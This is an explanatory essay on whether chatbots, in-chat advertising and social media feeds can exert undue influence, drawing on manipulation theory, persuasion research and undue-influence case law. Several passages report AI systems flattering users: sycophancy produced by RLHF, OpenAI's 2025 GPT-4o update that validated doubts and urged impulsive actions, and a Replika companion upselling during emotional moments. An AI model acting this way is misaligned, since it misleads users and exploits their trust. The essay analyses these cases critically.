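# Can chatbots, promotion and social media together exert undue influence?

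## The claim and the three channels of influence

A court finds undue influence when excessive persuasion has overcome a person's free will and produced an unfair result, as when a carer talks a frail relative into changing a will. In the 2020s a number of writers applied the idea to technology. They argue that software, advertising and social media can influence people in much the same way, and some call the result "brainwashing".

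In its strongest form, the claim combines three channels of influence. A person talks for hours a day with a chatbot that was rewarded in training for pleasing people. The chatbot has been promoted as a friend or an expert, and promotion may also reach the person inside the conversation. The person gets the rest of their news and company from a social media feed where software picks the posts and some accounts that appear to be people are automated. The claim is that these channels, though each might be harmless alone, together surround the person, wear down independent judgment and leave behind beliefs and choices that are no longer the person's own. The Consilience Project, which publishes long essays on technology and society, already holds that social media alone has put large parts of the population under undue influence.

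This packs three questions into one, and they call for different kinds of evidence:

- Can these channels amount to undue influence? The term has a legal test behind it, so the answer depends partly on law.
- Does the psychology of coercive persuasion support the claim? Coercive persuasion is the theory that sustained control of a person's surroundings, relations and information can remake beliefs and identity. Robert Jay Lifton and Edgar Schein built it largely on interviews with people who had come out of Chinese captivity in the 1950s.
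- What separates any of this from ordinary persuasion, which changes minds by giving reasons or appeals that a person can see and weigh? Sermons, advertisements and advice from friends all change minds, and few people would call them undue for that reason alone.

### Chatbots

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. The model makes a poor assistant at this stage, so developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Engineers first tune the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the engineers rate them with "reward signals", and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness and safety, as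 well as whether users like the answer.

Human approval enters training through comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and stands in for them during training. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its weakness is that people may prefer the answer that agrees with them. A model that learns this preference becomes sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

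When does training make the tendency worse? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out an exact condition. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and ask how often the model endorses it. In their idealised version of the training, each answer the original model might have given gets a new weight, e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. Suppose the original model endorses the false belief with probability p. Training then changes that probability by

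p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers, m₀ the average weight of the correcting ones, and Z the average over all answers. Agreement rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose the original model agrees 30% of the time, and the average weight is 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones. Agreement then rises to about 39%. If the model starts out agreeing only 1% of the time, the same weights raise agreement to about 1.5%. The same weights therefore change a model's answers much less when it is nearly certain of the facts than when it is unsure.

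This bias comes from the reward, and optimisation cannot create it by itself. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the raters in systems that learn from human preferences. In their experiments, rewards favouring agreement were common, and the models drifted accordingly in every set-up they tried.

Something like this had already happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Trial users had liked the new version, and the company launched it even though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI's own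 early assessment does not separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes, but it shows how users can rate a product highly because of the same fault that makes it unsafe.

Memory is a second factor, because many chatbots now keep details about a user between sessions, and a model with a record of its user's opinions has more to agree with. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, separates three ways this can go wrong: accepting the user's false facts, confirming "memories" the system never stored, and taking the user's side in every moral or social dispute. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports the effect described in its title, but its participants all talked with a single small model. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

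Using a chatbot repeatedly may affect people more than whether it remembers them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people sought advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used a model that drew on their earlier conversations, some used one that drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand, and the rest used one with no personalisation. Several of the changes in how people dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure, whichever version they used. The study lasted only five days, while the people in the claim have often been talking to a chatbot for months.

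Chatbots make repetition easy because they are available at any hour. An article from the University of Southern Queensland (2025) connects the appeal of "always-available" AI companions with loneliness, which affects about one in six people worldwide. People also use general chatbots more over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. By then they have also tried twice as many kinds of task, so the extra messages may be about practical tasks, such as spreadsheets and recipes, rather than personal matters.

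Chatbots reach a very large number of people. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late September 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). In the United States, about half of adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). The claim is about people who use chatbots heavily, but these figures also include light users, since one message in seven days is enough to make someone a weekly user.

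### Promotion

Companies promote chatbots, and they also promote other things through chatbots. The two raise different worries.

Promotion shapes what people expect of a chatbot before they use it. According to the University of Southern Queensland article, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, X and Snapchat have all promoted their own AI companions, so the firm that runs the feed often sells the companion too. Promoting the product as a friend, carer or expert can give it apparent authority, the standing that leads people to defer to whoever is influencing them.

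Messages delivered through a chatbot arrive while the person is working something out. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes an advertising system in ChatGPT that reads the context of the current conversation and picks an ad to match. In some countries, and with some settings, it also uses context from the user's wider history with the product. The ad business reached a rate of $1 billion a year in under 200 days. OpenAI states that it labels every ad and keeps it separate from the answers, that advertisers do not influence what ChatGPT says, and that they never see private conversations. A user who can recognise an ad can discount it, which would be much harder with a paid recommendation inside the answer. It therefore matters a good deal whether the separation holds, and for now the main source on that is OpenAI, which sells the ads. The company also plans to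 explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with customers in ChatGPT.

Sometimes the chatbot a user confides in also advertises its own paid features. Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, described one case on stage in Cascade PBS's *Radiolab*. She had set up a companion named Lila on the app Replika. When a conversation became more emotional, the app would interrupt with an offer from its paid tier, such as a "spicy selfie". Lila also kept misquoting Lemov's favourite song while complimenting her on her taste. This is a useful example, but it is only one user's anecdote.

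### Social media

A social media platform holds far more posts than anyone could read, so software chooses which ones to show. A typical system estimates how likely a user is to click, watch, reply to or share each candidate post. It combines these estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first, which is called ranking by predicted engagement. The score does not account for accuracy unless the company designs it to. Ranking also causes amplification, meaning that posts that provoke reactions reach more people than they otherwise would.

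A television broadcaster sent the same programme to millions of viewers and learned about their reactions later, from polls and focus groups. A phone shows each person a different sequence and records the response to every item. This contrast is central to The Consilience Project's argument. A feed resembles a chatbot with a thumbs-up button in that both adjust to a record of what people have liked.

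Bots are social media accounts run by software. One operator can run many of them to make a view look popular or a quarrel look widespread. Presenting such posts as independent public opinion is called astroturfing. Bots can also affect how posts are ranked, because fake likes and replies may cause the platform's software to show a post to more people.

Until recently, running convincing fake accounts required human staff, whom so-called troll farms paid to post under invented names. In *Chatbot-Generated Propaganda Threatens Democracy*, an interview with Frances (2026), Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that propagandists no longer need "an army of humans" because chatbots can do the work more cheaply and effectively. Pierre is giving an opinion and offers no count of such accounts. The technical claim doesn't depend on a count, because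 a language model that can act as one user's companion can also write posts for a hundred invented people.

### Who speaks of brainwashing

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" in 1950 as a translation of a Chinese phrase meaning "wash brain". The idea alarmed Americans nationwide in 1953, when 21 American prisoners of the Korean War chose to go to China instead of home. Two recent histories follow the idea from the Cold War into digital life.

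Lemov (2025) applies it further in *The Instability of Truth*. She coined the term "hyper-persuasion" for the highly targeted techniques that modern media make possible. In *Von ‹harter› zu ‹sanfter› Gehirnwäsche* (Lemov, Kennaway and Bösel, 2025), an interview in German, she contrasts the mass persuasion of the mid-twentieth century, which addressed a shapeless crowd, with hyper-persuasion, which addresses one person and may use that person's own data. She told the Harvard Gazette in *Brainwashing?* that social media, companion bots and the culture of cryptocurrency investment all offer "a highly targeted form of emotional connectedness that often has a coercive element".

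Lemov describes a process with two stages. The first is "ungrounding", in which someone scrolling through bad news takes one shock after another and loses their bearings. The second is "milieu control", Lifton's term, in which messages come only from certain sources. Lemov grants that people expose themselves to all this voluntarily, but adds that they can't seem to stop. She thinks this can still be brainwashing, because she understands coercive persuasion as coercion in which the person to some degree takes part. That is a looser sense of "coercive" than force or threat. She used to draw a firm line between the "hard" brainwashing of prison camps and the "soft" kind found online, but gave it up when cases, especially cults, turned out to have features of both.

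She has less support for extending her claim from individuals to crowds. On the *Radiolab* stage she recalled a psychologist from MKUltra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme, who admitted that the project had failed to produce a programmed assassin but said that it could shift the behaviour of about 10% of a population. Cascade PBS reported the remark without citing a study, so the figure is best treated as an old boast.

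Joel Dimsdale, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at the University of California, San Diego, covers much of the same ground in *Dark Persuasion: A History of Brainwashing from Pavlov to Social Media* (2021). The "Pavlov" of the subtitle refers to a 1924 flood in what is now St Petersburg that nearly drowned the caged dogs in Ivan Pavlov's laboratory. Dimsdale writes in *Brainwashing Has a Grim History That We Shouldn’t Dismiss*, on the history site Bunk, that the dogs forgot what they had learned and their dispositions changed, and that a trickle of water later upset one of them again. The book then covers Stalin's show trials, the Korean War, the CIA's experiments, and the cults of Jonestown and Heaven's Gate.

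Dimsdale uses the word "brainwashing" more carefully than Lemov does. In The Daily Beast's *The Many Faces of Brainwashing*, he explained that coercion distinguishes brainwashing from persuasion, and that experts have always preferred the more precise term "coercive persuasion". He does see a likeness in online movements such as QAnon, a conspiracy theory with a large internet following, because people who stay long enough get "hooked", whatever first drew them in. He also observes that beliefs about persecution grow when people are isolated and cannot check what they hear against other sources. Even so, a reviewer of *Dark Persuasion* for The New Republic thought the language of brainwashing was left over from the Cold War and poorly suited to present problems.

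## How persuasion differs from manipulation and coercion

Persuasion lets people weigh what they hear, whereas coercion uses force or threats to leave them no acceptable alternative. Manipulation deceives people, exploits their weaknesses or bypasses their judgment without forcing them. Critics of chatbots, advertising and social media feeds mostly accuse them of manipulation, since nobody threatens the user.

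*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates the differences with a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out later on long days, so late shifts would bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the team can consider the argument or the money and still say no. If she threatens to fire them and they have no other way to earn a living, she coerces them. If she makes the same threat but can't carry it out, she manipulates them, because they decide based on a false belief about their options. People who were coerced can usually explain afterwards exactly why they acted as they did, while people who were manipulated often can't.

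### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what all manipulation has in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

If manipulation is defined strictly as influence that bypasses reason, very little in ordinary life qualifies. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked as legend has it, with a message too brief to notice making people go and buy a drink. But nagging, sulking and laying on guilt do not bypass the other person's reasoning, so the strict definition misses most of what people call manipulation. A looser definition that counts any non-rational influence is far too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview.

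Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which makes awareness the test rather than reason. They imagine someone who loves martinis but should not drink. Some friends tempt her by putting fine martinis in front of her, and she can see what they are doing. Other friends, who have heard that she plans an evening of drinking, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. By this definition, only the friends who post the articles manipulate her, because they steer what feels to her like her own decision. This is manipulation even though the articles may be accurate and she is better off sober.

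The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that nobody sees everything that shapes a choice. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet, for example, need not come with an explanation of the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can safely assume the picture is meant to discourage smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers. This reply also applies well to social media. Few users know how a ranking system works, but a user who assumes that it picks posts to hold her attention is much better placed than one who takes her feed for a fair sample of public opinion.

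Open pressure is harder for this account to explain. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, but most people would call the nagging manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that pressure the target can't resist is coercion, and that a target who can resist but gives in has simply acted on bad reasons. This stretches "coercion" a long way, because it implies that friends who offer a martini to someone who truly can't refuse it have coerced her, even though they made no threat.

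On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a fixation on a detail that hardly matters to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago, the model case, fills Othello with false beliefs and with a jealousy that the facts do not warrant. Emotional blackmail fits these accounts less well. A man who says he will end a friendship unless he gets his way may be telling the truth, and the fear of losing him may be reasonable.

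Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether the influencer has to know that the belief he encourages is faulty, or whether it only has to be faulty in fact. A salesman who sincerely believes in a useless cure is manipulating his customers only on the second view.

Pressure accounts start from cases like the blackmailer. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a case in 1986 in which a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient doubts that taking it is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. This isn't coercion, because he could have refused, or persuasion, because no reason convinced him. But pressure can't explain all manipulation, because Iago applies hardly any, and most philosophers who give pressure accounts claim only that it explains some.

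One option is to count both trickery and pressure as manipulation, as Joel Rudinow more or less did in 1978. This covers the most cases but doesn't explain why one word should apply to such different things. Robert Noggle (2025) suggests that both involve a mistake. The tricked person takes on a faulty belief or feeling, and the pressured person acts against his own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks no strict definition will work. Anne Barnhill's advice seems the most useful for judging technology. She recommends identifying the particular feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem.

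### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Google DeepMind, gives good reasons not to infer manipulation from a bad result, as people often do. It uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term that covers two main kinds, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Both definitions cover output that reinforces what a user already believes as well as output that changes it.

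Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm is damage to the person's autonomy or judgment along the way, whatever the outcome. A chatbot might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. The outcome is terrible, but the process was rational persuasion. In the case of the friends who secretly posted the calorie articles, the outcome was good but the process was suspect. So a ruined marriage or an emptied bank account after months of chatbot use doesn't by itself show that the chatbot manipulated anyone, and a customer being happy doesn't rule manipulation out.

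El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also point out that persuasion in long conversations can happen in small steps that people may not notice. They concede that real conversations mix the two kinds of persuasion. A fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shame a client about his body.

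### Cialdini's principles and their measured strength

Psychologists have mostly asked which kinds of influence work, and left aside which are fair. The best-known list comes from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini, who has named seven principles:

- reciprocity: people return favours
- commitment and consistency: people stick to what they have already said or done
- social proof: people follow what others do
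- liking: people agree more readily with those they like
- authority: people defer to experts and officials
- scarcity: people want what is running out
- unity: people go along with those who share their identity

Social proof and authority have the firmest support. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it. A single dissenter cut that rate to between 5% and 10%. Bond's 2005 meta-analysis of 125 studies of this type found a large average effect of 0.89 standard deviations. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. Haslam and colleagues (2014) pooled 21 versions and found that 43.6% of people obeyed. These large effects came from arranging a whole situation, with a unanimous group or an official standing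 by. The experiments measured what people said or did in a laboratory and don't show that anyone's convictions changed.

Techniques that rely only on clever asking do much less. In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone asks for a small favour first and a larger one later, counting on the wish to be consistent. Several meta-analyses put its average effect at about r = 0.15 to 0.17, where 0 means the technique makes no difference and 1 means it decides the answer. That amounts to 2% or 3% of the variation in who complies. If half of all the people asked say yes, an r of 0.16 means that about 58 in 100 agree when the technique is used and 42 in 100 when it is not. The difference would be useful to a charity, but most people would have given the same answer either way.

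In the door-in-the-face technique, the asker makes a request so large that people refuse it, then makes the smaller request they wanted granted all along. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found an effect of r = 0.14 on whether people agreed to the request, but only 0.08 on whether they carried it out. By the same conversion to head counts, the smaller effect means that 54 people in 100 carried out the request after the technique, compared with 46 in 100 without it.

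The evidence for the psychology behind the consistency principle has weakened too. In a classic method for studying it, people write an argument against their own opinion, and cognitive dissonance theory predicts that their opinion will then shift to match. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* calls into question whether this method gives robust evidence for the theory.

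Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, looked for Cialdini's principles of persuasion in what chatbots write. They told 20 language models that a user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts, using every ordered pair of 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic. Every model encouraged some conversions more than the reverse. The researchers then examined 28 answers for persuasive language and found commitment and consistency in 23, authority in 17, social proof in nine and liking in seven, with no sign of reciprocity, scarcity or unity.

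It is easy to read too much into these counts. The researchers chose four answers at each of seven levels, from strong discouragement to strong encouragement, so forceful answers were far more common in the sample than in the full set. One author did the labelling, and the study did not measure any effect on users. The labels also cover much sensible advice. Suggesting that someone read a faith's scriptures or attend a service counted as commitment, since small steps can draw a person in, and suggesting that they talk to a religious leader counted as authority. A friend giving careful advice would score highly on the same test. Cialdini's principles describe how people come to agree, and both honest and dishonest persuaders use them.

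### Whether strength alone makes influence wrongful

California's statute on undue influence uses the phrase "excessive persuasion", which suggests that persuasion can become wrongful simply because there is too much of it. The pressure account, which puts persuasion and coercion at two ends of a scale, suggests the same. An influence that almost nobody can resist does seem to leave people without a choice.

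Strength alone can't determine whether an influence is wrong. A mathematician who follows a valid proof cannot help accepting the theorem, and people who smell smoke and hear an alarm leave the building. These influences are close to irresistible, yet they wrong nobody. A fraudulent email that fools one recipient in ten thousand is a very weak influence, but sending it is wrong even if it fools no one.

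A better test is whether the influence would work just as well if the claim were false. People stop being convinced by a proof once they spot a gap in it, whereas the fraudulent email never depended on being true. The philosopher Claudia Mills similarly writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason may serve them as well as a good one. On this view, it is a warning sign if a method can bring nearly anyone to whatever conclusion its user chooses, because the truth of the conclusion is probably not what convinces them.

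Persistent persuasion is difficult to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This is too much influence, but it doesn't look like manipulation, since every argument may be honest. If the listener finally agrees just to get some peace, however, the arguments have become a form of pressure. Repetition can change why someone gives in, which is probably the truth in the idea of excessive persuasion.

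The strength of an influence also affects how much harm it does and what anyone can prove about it. A method that shifts agreement by an average of a few percentage points could matter a great deal across millions of people, and experiments on how far chatbots move opinion usually report averages of this kind. But such an average doesn't show that any one person's free will was overcome, which is what a court has to find.

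### Four examples

Suppose a charity sends out a photograph of a hungry child with a true account of a famine. The appeal does not seem manipulative, even though the photograph moves people more than a table of figures would. Readers know that the charity wants money, and distress is a fitting response to a famine. The loosest version of the bypassing account would still count the appeal as manipulative, so that version seems too broad. The appeal would be manipulative if the charity had searched for the one starving child in a district with plenty of food, because the photograph, though genuine, would leave readers with a false belief.

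A salesman tells every customer that the jacket looks wonderful. Customers who know he says this to everyone don't take the compliment seriously. The flattery becomes manipulative when a customer takes it for an honest opinion, because she then relies on a judgment the salesman never made. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that ingratiation makes people like the flatterer more, but the liking did not necessarily bring the flatterer any reward. Such flattery is a minor wrong with an unreliable effect, and few people would call it undue influence.

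A doctor firmly tells a patient to take a drug and explains what is likely to happen without it. The patient reasonably defers to her because she knows more than he does. In Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, the patient gave way to the doctor's displeasure instead. Both doctors could use the same firm words, so a transcript might not be enough to tell the two cases apart. It would help to know how the doctor treats patients who refuse.

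Even a scrupulous doctor must mention either an operation's 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate first, and patients seem more willing to have the operation when it is described by its survival rate. Because the doctor cannot avoid this choice, some writers conclude that deliberately choosing the more persuasive wording cannot be manipulative. The Encyclopedia disagrees, comparing the doctor's situation to a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other but a man is still not entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

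A chatbot that agrees with everything is the hardest of the four to classify. It applies no pressure and may have no hidden plan. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone who intends the influence to be hidden, so by their definition the chatbot is manipulating people only if its developer meant it to. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion without requiring intent, because a system can change people's beliefs without anyone intending it to. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended this.

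The trickery account fits the agreeable chatbot better, if it requires only that the resulting belief is in fact faulty. A user who is told that her business plan is excellent takes the praise as evidence about the plan. If the chatbot would have praised any plan, the praise is not evidence, and she overestimates how much support the plan has. The philosopher Michael Klenk would locate the fault in carelessness, since on his account manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. A developer who rewards a model for pleasing users, without checking whether it pleases them with falsehoods, comes close to that description. The chatbot's influence is therefore manipulative in its effect on the user's judgment, and the blame depends on what the developer knew and did. The harm depends on what the user asked about, and false reassurance about stopping medication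 can do much more harm than false praise for a cake recipe.

### Marks of ordinary persuasion

Four marks help to tell ordinary persuasion from the rest, although each of them faces an objection.

- Openness: the person can tell who is trying to influence them, and roughly why. But nagging and guilt trips are completely open, and most people still call them manipulative.
- Truth: the persuader says nothing false and leaves no false impression. But the friends who planted the calorie articles may have told no lies, while an honest adviser can be wrong without manipulating anyone.
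- Respect for judgment: the persuader offers reasons, or appeals to feelings that fit the facts, and leaves the person to weigh them. But philosophers have not agreed on which appeals to feeling pass this test, and hardly any human conversation consists of reasons alone.
- Freedom to leave: the person can refuse, or end the conversation, without a penalty. But the victim of a confidence trick is free to walk away at any moment, and stays because the trick has removed the wish to go.

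## Undue influence in law and whether it reaches software

A court can undo a gift, a will or a contract because of undue influence, even if the person who signed it understood it and nobody lied or made threats. The judge looks at how the person came to want the transaction, and cancels it if the decision was really someone else's.

The doctrine of undue influence comes from English equity, the body of law that judges developed to give relief where the stricter common law gave none. The common law released people from promises made under duress, but at first duress meant little more than physical violence. Equity also covered subtler kinds of pressure, many of them religious. *Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) describes laws from 1279 onwards that limited how religious institutions could acquire land, and cases from 1764 in which judges ruled against religious leaders who had exploited their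 followers.

### Allcard v Skinner and the presumption

The leading case is less clear-cut. In 1868 a priest introduced Allcard, a 26-year-old woman who had inherited money from her father, to an Anglican sisterhood that worked among the London poor. She joined, vowed poverty and obedience, and gave the sisterhood money and railway stock. Its rules barred her from seeking outside advice without the superior's consent. She left in 1879, and in 1885 she sued the superior to recover gifts worth £10,171.

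The trial judge ruled against Allcard because she had known about the vows when she joined and had taken advice from her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal held in 1887 that judges should look at her position when she made each gift, and by then she was living under the rule of obedience with no independent adviser. The judges found that nobody had pressed her and that the superior had kept nothing for herself. They still presumed undue influence from the relationship, and the superior could not disprove it. Allcard lost anyway because she had waited six years after leaving before she asked for the money back.

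The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) sets out the modern English version of this presumption. Most of the eight appeals involved wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls explained that a claimant normally has to prove two things. She must have trusted the other party with her affairs, or he must have gained some other hold over her. The transaction must also call for an explanation, because friendship, family feeling or charity do not readily account for it. If she proves both and the other party has no good answer, the court infers undue influence.

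In some relationships, including those between solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and child, judges presume influence without requiring the claimant to prove trust. Allen adds religious advisers and their followers. The transaction must still call for an explanation, since otherwise parents would have to justify every birthday present from their children.

The recipient of a gift usually rebuts the presumption by showing that the giver had independent advice, meaning that a qualified person with no stake in the gift explained what it was and what it would do. Lord Nicholls warned that such advice does not always rebut the presumption. A person may fully understand a gift and still make it under someone else's influence, so the judge has to decide whether the advice freed the giver from that influence.

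Recipients can find the presumption very hard to rebut. In the Australian case *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna Inc*, a Hare Krishna follower gave away her family home, worth $87,000, after reading scriptures about giving. The community had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood its teaching. The court still found undue influence, largely because the gift was so large and unwise.

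### Overpersuasion

A claimant can also win without a relationship of trust, by showing that someone put too much pressure on them at a moment of weakness. The main American authority is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. According to his complaint, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They told him they had his interests at heart and there was no time to see a lawyer. They said the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once. He signed the resignation. A court dismissed the charges the following month, and he asked for his job back.

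The judges rejected his claim of duress because the district was entitled to start dismissal proceedings and so could lawfully threaten them. They rejected his claim of fraud because he had not alleged that the officials knowingly said anything false. They allowed his claim of undue influence to go ahead, defining it as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Undue influence combines a susceptible person with excessive pressure, and a large amount of one can make up for a small amount of the other, so ordinary pressure may be too much for someone who is ill or grieving. Extraordinary pressure may be too much for anyone.

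The court listed seven signs of overpersuasion:

- a discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time
- a deal completed in an unusual place
- a demand to finish the business at once
- heavy emphasis on what will go wrong if the person delays
- several persuaders against one person
- no independent adviser on the weaker side
- claims that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser

No single sign is decisive, but several together may show that the persuasion was excessive. In one of the court's examples, an estate agent and four companions came to a woman's house at one in the morning and told her a land deal would collapse unless she signed immediately.

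The court also said the district could have avoided the problem if the superintendent had called Odorizzi to his office during working hours, explained the same options, and given him a night to think and talk to a lawyer. The choice would have been just as unpleasant, but Odorizzi would have had little to complain about. The doctrine does not cover ordinary regrets, so a woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot return it just because the saleswoman used all her wiles.

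### California's four factors

California later put the doctrine into a statute. The "excessive persuasion" in its definition may lead a person either to act or to refrain from acting, and FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025) lists four factors that the court must consider:

- **Vulnerability.** This may come from illness, disability, injury, age, lack of education, impaired thinking, emotional distress, isolation or dependency. It also matters whether the influencer knew of the weakness or should have known.
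- **Apparent authority.** The influencer may be a relative, carer, doctor, lawyer, spiritual adviser or expert, or someone with a legal duty to look after the victim's interests.
- **Tactics.** These include controlling the victim's medication, sleep, basic needs, contact with others or access to information, and using affection, intimidation or coercion. They also include starting changes to the victim's property or rights, making them hastily, secretly or at a bad time or place, and claiming expertise in such changes.
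- **Equity of the result.** The court looks at what the victim lost, whether the act departed from earlier intentions, how the value given compares with any services received, and whether the change suits the length and nature of the relationship.

Under the statute, an unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. The statute sets no weight for each factor, and a court can find undue influence even if one of them is weak. Affection is among the listed tactics, but most carers are fond of the people they look after, so affection alone is weak evidence.

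### A carer and an isolated patient

*Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), a decision of the England and Wales Court of Appeal, shows how the factors work in a real carer's case, although the judges applied English law. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher, lived alone in Essex. In 1998 a neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him clinging to railings outside a supermarket and helped him home. She began to shop for him and later cooked him two meals a day. In September 1999, on the evening he went into hospital after a fall, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. She and her son, a former bank manager, did so within weeks, and she received £297,005. Pritler died that November, and a cousin sued.

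Pritler was clearly vulnerable. He was 73, depended on other people to get about, and probably had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid on the brain. Osborn knew he was vulnerable, because she had told his care coordinator that she was worried about his memory. But the trial judge thought Pritler could still form his own judgments.

Osborn also had apparent authority, because she was his carer and could draw on his bank account to pay his bills. Her son's work at a bank would have made the paperwork look more respectable, even though he said he was acting only for his mother.

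The evidence on tactics is much weaker. The trial judge found that the gift was entirely Pritler's idea and that he had raised it three times before, while Osborn politely said nothing. She did not threaten him or keep visitors away. But the decisive conversation took place on the day he went into hospital, she wrote out all four cheques, and she never told him how much he was giving her. After his death she hid the gift from his relatives.

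The result was plainly unfair. He gave away almost 92% of his savings and investments, a gift too large to be explained by eighteen months of shopping and meals. Selling the investments exposed him to a tax bill of nearly £50,000, when he had about £27,000 left in the bank.

The English judges cancelled the gift without evidence of pressure, because Osborn could not rebut the presumption of undue influence. Her lawyers had conceded that the donor trusted her and that the gift needed explaining, and nobody had advised him. The claim would be harder to prove under California's definition, because a judge would need to find that excessive persuasion overcame the donor's will, and the trial judge had found no pressure. It would be much easier to prove if Osborn had proposed the gift, told him that she could not go on cooking for him otherwise, and turned his cousins away at the door.

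### Whether the doctrine is too vague

Judges admit that they cannot define undue influence precisely. Lord Nicholls thought one could say only that the consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". SDSU's training handout *Legal Definitions of Undue Influence* shows that American definitions also differ. The American Bar Association and American Psychological Association describe influence that amounts to deception, force or coercion and destroys a person's free agency. Missouri's criminal law covers people who use their authority over an elderly or disabled person to take unfair advantage of that person's vulnerable state of mind. Pritler's neighbour might fit Missouri's wording but fall well short of the associations' definition.

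This vagueness can hide prejudice. Scholars have complained for decades that judges and juries use the doctrine to keep money within the family and to defeat gifts to unmarried partners or friends, and some want to abolish it. Several American states have instead strengthened it in response to the abuse of elderly people, by adding presumptions, allowing civil claims for undue influence as a form of elder abuse, and increasing the remedies for bad faith. Records of nearly 7,000 recent probate and trust cases in California suggest that these changes help. Challengers who used the newer rules recovered a larger share of the maximum they could have won than those who relied on the traditional doctrine alone. Outcomes also weren't meaningfully linked to the parties' relationship with the person who had died. This is good evidence against bias based on relationships, but it doesn't show that a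 lawyer could predict how a given case will end.

Boyle (2023), in *Undoing Undue Influence*, proposes dropping vulnerability from the test in contract disputes, because judges become subjective when they examine the victim's state of mind. Courts would then focus on what the influencer did. This approach would suit cases like the one o'clock visit, where the pressure would have been excessive for almost anyone. It would work poorly when ordinary conduct does unusual harm because the victim is ill or isolated, which is when people most often need the doctrine.

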